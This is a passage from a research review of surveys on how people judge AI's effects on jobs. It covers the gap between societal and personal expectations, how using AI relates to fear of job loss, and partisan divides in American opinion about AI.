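Most polls count people instead of averaging their probabilities, which can create a large gap between answers about society and answers about oneself even if nobody is mistaken. If each of 100 workers has a 30 percent chance of losing their job, all of them should say that AI will destroy jobs, and none should say that they will probably lose their own. If the risk were spread unevenly, up to 59 workers could correctly put their own chance just above 50 percent, with the rest almost completely safe. The same 30 expected losses are therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 59 percent of workers expecting to lose their own job.

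To find a mistake in people's answers, a survey has to ask what share of jobs AI will eliminate and how likely each respondent is to lose their own job to it, and both questions must cover the same workers and period. None of the surveys in the table does this. Pew's two questions cover the same people and period, but they ask about a "negative impact" and not for numbers. Some other surveys ask for the numerical odds of losing one's own job, which is one of the two estimates required.

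The number of jobs can also fall without anyone being dismissed, if companies don't replace people who retire. Conversely, AI could eliminate millions of jobs and create as many new ones, so people could lose their jobs while the total stayed the same. The 71 percent who expect fewer jobs have therefore not said how many current workers they expect to lose theirs.

Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job* comes closer to comparing quantities. It found that 64 percent of American adults thought it likely that AI would do most jobs in the country in 25 years, but only 23 percent thought it could do theirs. If AI could do more than half of today's jobs, at least 27 of every 100 workers would be wrong about their own. However, the personal question may have been about today's AI, and in 25 years many current workers will have retired and the jobs will have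 changed.

Muniak found that Poles' estimates of the risk from AI rose from a city to a country to the world. This order makes sense if respondents took "a person in the world" to mean at least one person somewhere, because a larger population is more likely to include someone whom AI harms. If they took it to mean a typical person, the result looks like a mistake. In a representative sample of Poles, the average risk to the respondents should equal the average risk to a Polish citizen, and the risk that AI harms at least one person in a family should be higher than either.

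Eom and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking about "the average American", and people still rated the risk to themselves lower. This is better evidence of a mistake, but it isn't proof, because the survey collected ratings instead of probabilities.

### What could produce the gap

People are more often unsure about AI's impact on themselves than on society, but this explains little of Pew's gap. Nineteen percent were unsure about themselves and 13 percent about society. Leaving out unsure respondents reduces the gap in negative answers only from nine points to seven or eight, and increases the gap in positive answers from seven points to about ten. Uncertainty matters more among people aged 65 and over, of whom 29 percent were unsure about themselves and 21 percent about society. Leaving out the unsure respondents in this age group reduces its gap in negative answers from seven points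 to five.

Real differences between jobs clearly influence the personal answers. In the Philadelphia survey, people in information, professional and business services were more likely to agree than disagree that AI was affecting their own job, by 7 points. In construction, people were more likely to disagree, by 41 points. The two sectors were much closer on whether AI was affecting the job market, with agreement ahead by 59 points in the services and 40 in construction. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's results, white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about their own jobs (32 and 22 percent), but the two groups were almost equally likely to expect fewer opportunities for people in general.

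One would expect this if workers judge their own jobs from what they know about their work. But AI can change a job without threatening it. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Yet the Boston Fed found that workers with doctorates and professional degrees were the most likely to worry about losing their jobs, earning less or needing to find other work because of AI.

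Surveys can also create a gap by asking only employed people about their own jobs. The personal figure then leaves out anyone who has lost their job to AI and not found another. Ipsos found that unemployed workers were more likely to think AI was already having a negative effect on their line of work.

The YouGov survey gives some support to the availability explanation, which is that people see examples in the news of AI harming the country but have not seen such harm in their own lives. The survey asked about AI's effects so far, which respondents should be able to judge in their own case. Thirty-five percent said AI had been neither positive nor negative for them, and 21 percent said this about society.

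The same survey also found this gap for some other technologies. Fifty-three percent said social media had been bad for society, and 30 percent said it had been bad for them. The figures were 21 and 13 percent for smartphones, 16 and 8 percent for the internet, and 5 percent each for computers. An explanation that depends on AI being new or far in the future would be incomplete, because people have used social media for about twenty years and the gap is larger for social media than for AI.

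Negative news and people's high opinion of themselves could both cause this pattern. YouGov also asked whom people trust to use technology responsibly. Fifty-eight percent trusted themselves "a great deal", but only 10 percent had that much trust in "individual people". This gap would make sense if people picture themselves using technology sensibly and strangers misusing it, and there was some sign of this in the construal level replication.

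Comparative optimism remains plausible, but testing it requires asking respondents about others in the same position. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes surveys that do this with music industry workers and students. The workers compare AI's threat to their own jobs with its threat to others' jobs, and the students make the same comparison for academic skills. Preliminary results support the prediction that people see less risk to themselves, but the researchers were still collecting data.

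Muniak argues that the Polish pattern must be a general habit of mind because it hardly varies with age, education or employment. This is evidence against explanations based on people's particular circumstances, but the news could still explain the pattern, since Poles of every age and occupation hear about harm to strangers.

Optimism about the future cannot explain the gaps in the YouGov and Philadelphia surveys either, because they asked what AI had already done or was doing. Much of the difference between Pew's nine-point gap and Quinnipiac's 40-point gap probably comes from the questions themselves. Pew's smaller gap could easily result from a mixture of optimism, news coverage and concern about harms to society that people do not experience as personal losses.

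### Changes over time and differences between countries

Americans have become more worried about their own jobs and more pessimistic about the job market. Between Quinnipiac University's polls in April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of workers concerned about their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent. The gap between the two grew from 35 to 40 points, which could be chance. Over a similar period, the share of workers in the Boston Fed's survey who worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5 to roughly 10 percent.

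Whether the gap is narrowing also depends on how one measures it. In samples of equal size, for every 100 adults who expected fewer opportunities, 38 workers were concerned about their own jobs in 2025 and 43 in 2026. The gap therefore narrowed slightly as a ratio, even though it grew in percentage points.

Among young adults, the gap between expectations for jobs in general and concern about their own jobs shows no sign of narrowing. McClain and Park found that the share of people under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Generation Z (adults born since 1997) expecting fewer opportunities rose from 61 to 81 percent in a year, while the share of its employed members concerned about their own jobs rose from 19 to 26 percent. That gap widened from 42 to 55 points, though each poll included few young workers.

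Young people have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. The share of Generation Z who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 42 to 55 percent between the same two polls. Quinnipiac's question about "job opportunities for people" may also feel more personal to them than the question about their current job. A 22-year-old working in a café while looking for a first office job may not care whether AI makes café work obsolete, but will care a great deal if companies stop hiring junior staff.

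The gap also varies between countries. In Udemy's survey it was 31 points in the United Kingdom and 25 in the United States, while respondents in India were almost as concerned about themselves as about the economy. Udemy suggests that people in India's more collective culture see threats to a group as threats to themselves. But its Indian sample included only English-speaking internet users, who are more likely than other Indians to do office work that AI can do. They may have good reason to think they face at least as much risk as the rest of the country.

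In New Zealand, the gap is about as wide as in Quinnipiac's polls. Ipsos (2026) found that 58 percent of New Zealanders expected AI to make the job market worse in the next three to five years. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that 23 percent of workers there thought AI was likely to replace their job. A worse job market is again less severe than losing one's own job, so the 35-point difference does not measure optimism.

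Workers' sense of job security also varies between countries for reasons unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported a global survey by the payroll company ADP in which 5 percent of workers in Japan felt their jobs were secure, compared with 28 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Nigeria. To compare countries fairly, a survey would need to ask about job loss from any cause as well as from AI.

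## Stated odds of losing one's own job, and the effect of using AI

To find out whether workers underestimate the risk to their own jobs, researchers need probabilities rather than levels of worry. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100 percent, to lose their job in the next two years to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The average answer was 20 percent overall, 25 percent among workers who used generative AI in their job, and 18 percent among the rest.

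Added together, these answers amount to a forecast that one worker in five will lose their job to AI within two years. For comparison, Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13 percent. That comes to about 24 percent over two years. The average worker therefore rates the chance of losing their job to AI nearly as high as workers in 2024 rated the chance of losing it for any reason.

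### A high average and many people who feel safe

Despite the high average, 53 percent of non-users and 40 percent of users put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5 percent. The two results are compatible because a minority with high estimates can pull up an average. Suppose that the people who answered below 5 percent gave 2 percent on average. The others must then have averaged about 36 percent among non-users and 40 percent among users:

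non-users: 0.53 × 2 + 0.47 × 36 ≈ 18

users: 0.40 × 2 + 0.60 × 40 ≈ 25

Some of the high answers may not be real estimates, since people sometimes say "50 percent" when they mean they have no idea. If one worker in ten did this, those answers would contribute 5 of the 20 percentage points in the average.

Users put their chance of losing their job at 25 percent on average, but only 10 percent of them put it above 50 percent. A poll that counted only the people who expect to lose their job would therefore make users seem much less worried than the average does. Hartley and colleagues did not ask what share of all jobs AI would eliminate, so their survey can't show whether workers think they are safer than others.

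### What has happened to jobs so far

Hartley and colleagues tested whether these fears had come true by comparing occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with occupations where it can do few, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI was putting people out of work, job postings should have fallen more in the occupations where AI can do more, and more workers there should have become unemployed. The estimates fit that pattern but could easily be due to chance. Where expected AI use was ten percentage points higher, postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1 percent.

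Hartley and colleagues overstate their findings on layoffs when they say they can rule out anything close to the large-scale displacement that people fear. Their confidence interval for layoffs extends to an extra 0.37 percentage points a month, which over two years would push about 8 or 9 percent of workers into unemployment, though many would find other jobs. One of their checks also gave a different result for job postings, which fell by a statistically significant 11 percent when they measured exposure by the tasks people actually use the chatbot Claude for. They give this result less weight because companies that already need to cut costs may be the quickest to adopt AI.

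Even a precise estimate of zero would not show that the workers were wrong. The data on postings end in February 2025 and the data on unemployment in November 2025. Non-users first answered the question in March 2026, about the period to March 2028. Users first answered it in 2025, and their two years are not over either. The fears are "not yet borne out" in the sense that it is too early to judge them. Hartley and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether workers are correctly predicting job losses or misreading their own experience.

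For the workers to be right, however, job losses would have to speed up greatly. Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* describes a survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026, in which only about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That figure leaves out people who lost a job to AI and were still out of work, and workers do not always know why they were dismissed. Employers have also expected cuts too soon. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 percent of respondents to its 2025 survey of companies expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction in 2026.

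AI may be harming people who are trying to get a job more than people who already have one. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to track employment from November 2022 to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap seems to have arisen mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

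*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports similar evidence from France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations fell too. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, by Fairlie and Wu (2026), found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also caution that their gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used.

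If companies are mainly cutting back on hiring, Hartley's question misses much of the harm, because nobody can lose a job they never got.

### Fear among people who use AI

Among workers who already used generative AI, those who used it more thought they were more likely to lose their job to it. Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupation and with similar backgrounds, and found that each extra ten hours of use a week went with a stated chance 3.2 percentage points higher. This is a modest difference, since the median user spent five hours a week with AI, and someone who used it for 40 hours would put their risk only about 11 points higher.

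Users' fear also varied with what they used AI for. Hartley and colleagues divided users into a more fearful and a less fearful half. Forty-nine percent of the less fearful half used AI for writing, compared with 34 percent of the more fearful half. The more fearful half were more likely to use it for technology design (19 percent versus 13), programming (17 versus 13) and mathematics (14 versus 10). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who use AI to draft text see it as an aid that speeds up their work, while people who watch it write code or design systems see that it can do a core part of their job.

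This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not ask which tasks were core to a person's job, so it cannot separate engineers who write as a side task from copywriters whose whole job is writing. The comparison of tasks also mixes occupations, so programmers may be more afraid because their jobs are at greater risk, regardless of what they have learned from using AI. Fear could also lead people to use AI, if workers who expect it to transform their occupation rush to master it.

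Two studies of people who use Claude found more mixed results. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), people whose work AI had sped up the most were more likely to see a threat to their own job than those who reported smaller gains. People whose work AI had slowed down were also worried. Some were artists and writers who found AI no help in their own work but still expected it to take their customers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used Claude to infer these worries from what people happened to write, so some of the classifications may be wrong.

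Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of their Claude use. People who delegated the most work to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year, yet they were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This seems to conflict with Hartley's finding about core tasks. The difference may depend on who benefits when AI does the work. Managers made up 23 percent of Anthropic's respondents. Someone who runs a business gains from handing tasks to AI, while an employee who does the same may be showing their employer that the job is unnecessary.

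A person can also benefit from AI and expect it to take their work. Of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 were in both groups. One graphic designer said that a logo that once took three to five days now took AI at most 15 minutes, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. The interviews are too few to show how common this view is.

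### Whether societal concern carries over into personal concern

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, measured how much more likely people are to expect AI to have a major effect on themselves if they expect it to have one on workers in general. Ford also asked whether this link was stronger among people who use AI heavily. The study is a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy group in Washington, and it reanalyses answers that 5,145 employed Americans gave Pew in December 2022.

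Ford tested three explanations of the self–society gap, each of which predicts something different for heavy users:

- If people overlook the risk to themselves because it seems abstract, using AI should make it vivid, and carry-over should be stronger among heavy users.
- If people reason their way to comforting conclusions, heavy users can use the mistakes they have seen AI make as proof that it could never do their job, and carry-over should be weaker.
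- If people have a fixed tendency to think that they are safer than others, carry-over should be the same however much they use AI.

Ford weighted the light users to match the heavy users on age, income, education, industry and other recorded traits. The table shows the estimated percentage of each group who expected a major impact on themselves.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a major impact on workers generally | 49 percent | 59 percent |
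| Do not expect a major impact on workers generally | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| Carry-over (the difference) | 40 points | 50 points |

Carry-over was therefore about 0.40 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users. The difference of 0.10 is unlikely to be due to chance, though its confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.17. Ford concludes that using AI makes people recognise the risk to themselves, and predicts that the gap will close as more people gain experience with it.

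The wording of Pew's questions makes this conclusion doubtful. Ford describes the answer "a major impact" as "concern", but the impact could be good. In the Pew Research Center (2023) questionnaire, 28 percent of all adults expected AI in the workplace to have a major impact on them personally, but only 15 percent said it would hurt them more than it helped. So at least 13 percent of adults expected a major impact but did not expect AI to do them more harm than good.

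The measure of "use" is even weaker. Ford describes it as hands-on engagement with AI, but the question in another Pew Research Center (2023) document was "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Heavy users were those who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly". ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks at the time, so most of these interactions must have been with features such as recommendations and spam filters. Only 51 percent of respondents knew that sorting email as spam uses AI. Of two people with the same phone and habits, the one who knew more about AI could therefore have counted as a heavy user and the other as a light user. The result may show that people who notice AI around them are more likely to expect it to affect their work, rather than that using AI changes their minds.

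Real differences between jobs could also explain the result, since people who often encounter AI may have jobs that it will affect more. Ford replies that these people should then expect a bigger personal impact even when they don't expect one on workers in general, and the survey found no such difference. But only 9 percent of that group expected a major personal impact. If working in an exposed job raised that figure by the same proportion as in the top row of the table, the increase would be less than two percentage points, which the survey was too small to detect. Ford acknowledges that the data cannot separate this possibility from the preferred explanation. The data also cannot rule out that people who already connect AI with their own work go on to use it more.

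The gap for social media is still wide after about twenty years of use, so it also gives little reason to expect the gap for AI to close by itself.

### Studies in which users worry less

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey by the US policy organisation Economic Innovation Group (EIG), found that workers who did not use AI tools were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call AI a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. The self–society gap was therefore 13 points narrower among users. Ford would also expect a narrower gap, but because users worry more about themselves. In this survey, it was narrower because users worried less about jobs in general.

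EIG's finding about careers seems to contradict Hartley's finding that users gave higher odds of losing their job than non-users did. This is at least partly because the surveys asked different questions. EIG asked workers whether AI was mainly a threat, an opportunity or neutral for their career. A programmer who sees a 25 percent chance of losing their job and a 75 percent chance of a large pay rise could sensibly choose "opportunity" and still raise the average odds of job loss in Hartley's survey. EIG also counted people who use AI only in their private lives as users, whereas Hartley and colleagues counted only use at work.

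EIG's survey also doesn't show that using AI makes people less worried. EIG suggests that using it may work like exposure therapy, by showing people what AI can't do, but people who are already optimistic may also be more willing to try it. Workers were more worried about AI if they thought good jobs were hard to find, were dissatisfied with their career or thought America no longer valued hard work. Together, these views accounted for about 46 percent of the variation that EIG's model could explain, and AI use accounted for about 38 percent.

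The relationship also differs between countries. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in the summer of 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India thought the reverse. In Denmark and India, using AI at work was associated with a perceived threat to one's own job that was 0.28 standard deviations higher and a perceived threat to society that was 0.17 lower. An Indian programmer might reasonably expect AI to replace outsourced coding and also to make the country richer.

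These differences are small and partly reflect how Jacobs measured the threats. The personal score includes the chance that AI will significantly change one's job, which many users may welcome, and AI's effect on one's whole industry. The societal score includes politics as well as jobs. The Indian sample was also unusual, since 84 percent had white-collar jobs and 77 percent had degrees.

### What happened when researchers assigned people to use AI

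*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a British experiment, the best available on whether using AI changes people's judgments. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two texts was more persuasive and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it. They then asked participants how likely they were to lose their job within five years, either to technology or to someone with better technological skills.

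The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, but on average it had no detectable effect on that fear. It made participants 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI benefits people like them or does more good than harm, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Most of those who used ChatGPT found it useful, so they were not reassured just because it had failed at the tasks.

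The average may hide opposite reactions among people with and without degrees. Among people without a degree, the share who thought they would probably lose their job to someone with better technological skills was 6 percent in the group without ChatGPT and 14 percent in the group with it. Among graduates, it was 11 percent without ChatGPT and 8 percent with it. People without degrees may have realised how much these skills could help a competitor. But Haslberger and colleagues compared several subgroups on many questions, so some differences probably arose by chance.

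Participants who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants felt safe themselves but saw that AI could harm others. If so, using AI can widen the self–society gap. But the researchers did not ask about other people's jobs, so this explanation is a guess about the participants' motives.

The experiment is good evidence that a short session with a chatbot does not, on average, make people fear for their jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of working with AI for months. The whole survey took about 28 minutes, and everyone in the comparison group already had a ChatGPT account, though 23 percent of participants said they never used theirs. The tasks mostly involved reading and writing, the kind of use associated with less fear in Hartley's survey. ChatGPT in 2023 was far less capable than the systems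 people use now, and it could not carry out long tasks by itself.

A new trial could give workers an AI agent for several weeks and randomly assign some of them to use it for drafting and others for the main tasks of their job. Before and after, the researchers would ask them what share of jobs like theirs AI will eliminate within two years and how likely they are to lose their own. If using AI narrows the gap between the two estimates, the researchers could see whether people raised their estimates for themselves, as Ford expects, or lowered their estimates for everyone else, as EIG's survey suggests.

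## Party and ideology in opinion about AI

Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about what AI will do to the job market, but the two groups are about equally worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Among people with jobs, 24 percent of Democrats and 26 percent of Republicans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The self–society gap was therefore 54 points for Democrats and 35 for Republicans.

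Democrats have not always been the more pessimistic party. Until about 2023, it was Republicans and conservatives who were warier of AI.

### How Democrats became the more worried party

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 Americans recruited online how comfortable they would be relying on AI to diagnose diseases and control driverless cars. Socially conservative participants were less comfortable with both. Someone one standard deviation more conservative was 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars, after accounting for age, gender, education and income. These relationships are weak, and conservatism alone explained no more than 4 percent of the variation in people's answers.

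Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives see AI as riskier because they are more sensitive to threats. In their data, the link between conservatism and discomfort with driverless cars disappeared once they controlled for perceived risk. This doesn't show that perceived risk caused the discomfort, because people who say that driverless cars are risky and that they would feel uncomfortable relying on them may be giving the same opinion twice. In a later study, conservatives trusted AI less only with tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences.

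At first, national surveys found the same difference between the parties. Pew has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. The share of Republicans fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. The parties were about level in 2025, but their opinions were moving in opposite directions.

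By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on several measures. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, though the gap shrinks to 11 points when the "somewhat concerned" are included. Some of the difference from Pew's result may arise because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Quinnipiac does not, so the partisans in its poll are probably more committed.

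A lasting conservative sensitivity to threats can't explain why Republicans became less worried. When people think of AI, they may now picture chatbots and the companies that sell them rather than machines that drive cars and diagnose diseases. President Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 can't explain most of the rise in Democrats' concern, because 15 of the 20 points came between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president and ChatGPT had just appeared.

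### Confidence in the government and in AI companies

The change of president had a clearer effect on whom people trust to control AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats.

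People's worry about AI and their confidence in its regulators can change independently, because worry depends on what they think the technology will do, while confidence depends on who is running the government. When the White House changed hands, Democrats had reason to expect less from federal regulators even if they thought AI was just as dangerous as before.

In a March 2025 survey about several regulators, reported in Anderson and Bishop's article, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. Both questions were about the same technology, so the answers must largely reflect what people think of the two governments.

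The wording of questions about regulation matters for the same reason. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Asking whether the government is doing enough invites people to judge the Trump administration. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked instead whether people wanted more regulation, and 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans did, a gap less than half as large.

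Opinions of AI companies have also divided along party lines. In 2024, about 60 percent of Democrats and about 60 percent of Republicans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, this share had risen to 65 percent among Democrats and fallen to 53 percent among Republicans. Axios reported a similar split in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

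Anthropic is an exception. Its score differed by only one point between the parties, although it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If voters simply sided with their leaders, Democrats should have liked Anthropic much more than Republicans did, but many respondents had probably never heard of the dispute.

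### Polls in autumn 2026

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Trump attacked AI "doomers" online in mid-September 2026. Republican voters do not seem to have adopted his view. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken that week, 73 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, while 77 percent approved of his performance as president. Most Republicans who did not approve of his AI policy were unsure about it rather than opposed to it.

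In a larger survey of 2,140 adults later that month, similar shares of both parties thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

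The table shows how much the size of the party gap depends on the question. All the polls are from 2026.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 24% | 26% | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI*, September |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 65% | 53% | Pew Research Center, February |
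| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 74% | 61% | Pew Research Center, February |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research, October |
| Expect fewer job opportunities | 78% | 61% | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Are very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Think AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow, September |
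| Think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI*, September |

The largest gaps are on questions about the president and the government's record, as one would expect if these questions have become badges of party identity. But the parties also differ more on whether they are very concerned about AI, and on whether it is developing too fast, than on their confidence in companies. In 2025 the parties had roughly the same concerns and disagreed only about whom to trust, but by late 2026 their concerns differed too. Concern and trust may also be connected, since people who don't expect the government to restrain AI have more reason to worry about it.

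People can support a party without trusting it on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, nearly everyone chose one, and 84 percent of Republicans chose their own. The late-September survey also let respondents say they trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters chose their own. A question that pushes people to choose a party can therefore make them look more loyal than they are.

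It isn't clear which party has the advantage on AI. Rothschild reported a September poll in which voters preferred Republicans by 42 to 40 percent. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42 to 29 percent.

### What predicts each kind of worry

The best evidence on whether politics influences personal and societal judgments differently predates ChatGPT. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2022), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 3,066 Americans and 2,081 Germans in early 2019. All were aged 18 to 55 and either had a job or were looking for one. They were asked about "digital technologies", which the researchers defined as including robotics, big data and AI.

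More than half of respondents in both countries expected these technologies to increase unemployment, and a little more than a quarter were concerned about losing their own job within five years. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Arntz and colleagues then estimated how each kind of worry varied with people's politics, income and work, holding their other recorded characteristics constant. The table compares pairs of groups using the American estimates, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the group named first was more pessimistic.

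| Groups compared | National unemployment | Inequality | Own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing and right-wing | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Poorer and richer households | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Workers whose job requirements had fallen and workers whose requirements had not changed | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Workers with only routine tasks and workers with none | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Left-wing Americans were more pessimistic than right-wing Americans about unemployment and especially inequality, but equally worried about their own jobs. By contrast, people in poorer households were much more worried about their own jobs than those in richer ones, but no more pessimistic about the country.

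The division is not perfect. People who did routine work were more pessimistic about national unemployment as well as their own jobs, perhaps because they assume other people's work is like theirs. Personal fear also varied somewhat with politics. Americans on the left and the right were slightly less worried about their own jobs than those in the middle, and people who trusted the government were more worried than those who did not.

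In Germany, being left-wing or right-wing didn't predict worry about unemployment or about one's own job. But Germans who distrusted the government were 0.34 standard deviations more pessimistic about unemployment than those with no strong view of the government, though no more worried about their own jobs. Political attitudes therefore predicted judgments about society in both countries, but the relevant attitudes differed.

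These results support the idea that personal judgments depend mainly on people's circumstances and societal judgments more on their politics. But all the recorded characteristics together explained only 18 percent of the variation in Americans' fear for their own jobs and 7 percent in their expectations about unemployment. The two questions are not perfectly matched, because the first covered five years and the second had no time limit.

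Quinnipiac's results suggest that the American pattern also applies to AI, but they are less precise. The true difference between employed Democrats and Republicans could be around ten points in either direction. Among Republicans, 56 percent were "not concerned at all" about their own job, compared with 40 percent of Democrats.

In the Axios Harris poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. Age may explain some of this gap, because young people are more likely to be Democrats and to be looking for the entry-level jobs that AI seems to threaten. Career opportunities also depend on the whole job market, so people may draw on their political views more when answering this question than when judging their current job.

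### Whether AI is a partisan issue yet

Two large studies seem to disagree about how far AI has become a partisan issue. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that this produced four groups. One group expected AI to help workers and lower prices.

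A significant portion of the public expected AI to harm consumers and to replace workers' skills rather than complement them. People with these beliefs were more likely to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

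Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that parties had taken no strong positions on AI. Yet in their late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, 66 percent of respondents in the comparison group expected AI to reduce jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

Battiston and colleagues also tested what would happen if politicians did take positions. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced speech by a fictitious politician, or no speech. The pessimistic speech increased the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. Each speech had more effect on people who started with the opposite view, so the speeches brought people's views closer together. The optimistic and balanced speeches also made people about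 3 points less willing to sign a petition about AI.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Borwein and colleagues looked at whether people's existing beliefs matched their party, which can happen without any campaign about AI. Someone who already distrusts large companies will probably expect them to use AI to replace workers. Battiston and colleagues tested how people respond to a new argument, using a speech by a fictitious politician rather than a well-known Democrat or Republican, so participants could agree with it without siding with a rival party. The experiment therefore doesn't show how voters would respond if real party leaders made the same arguments.

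### Identity, party leaders, values and information

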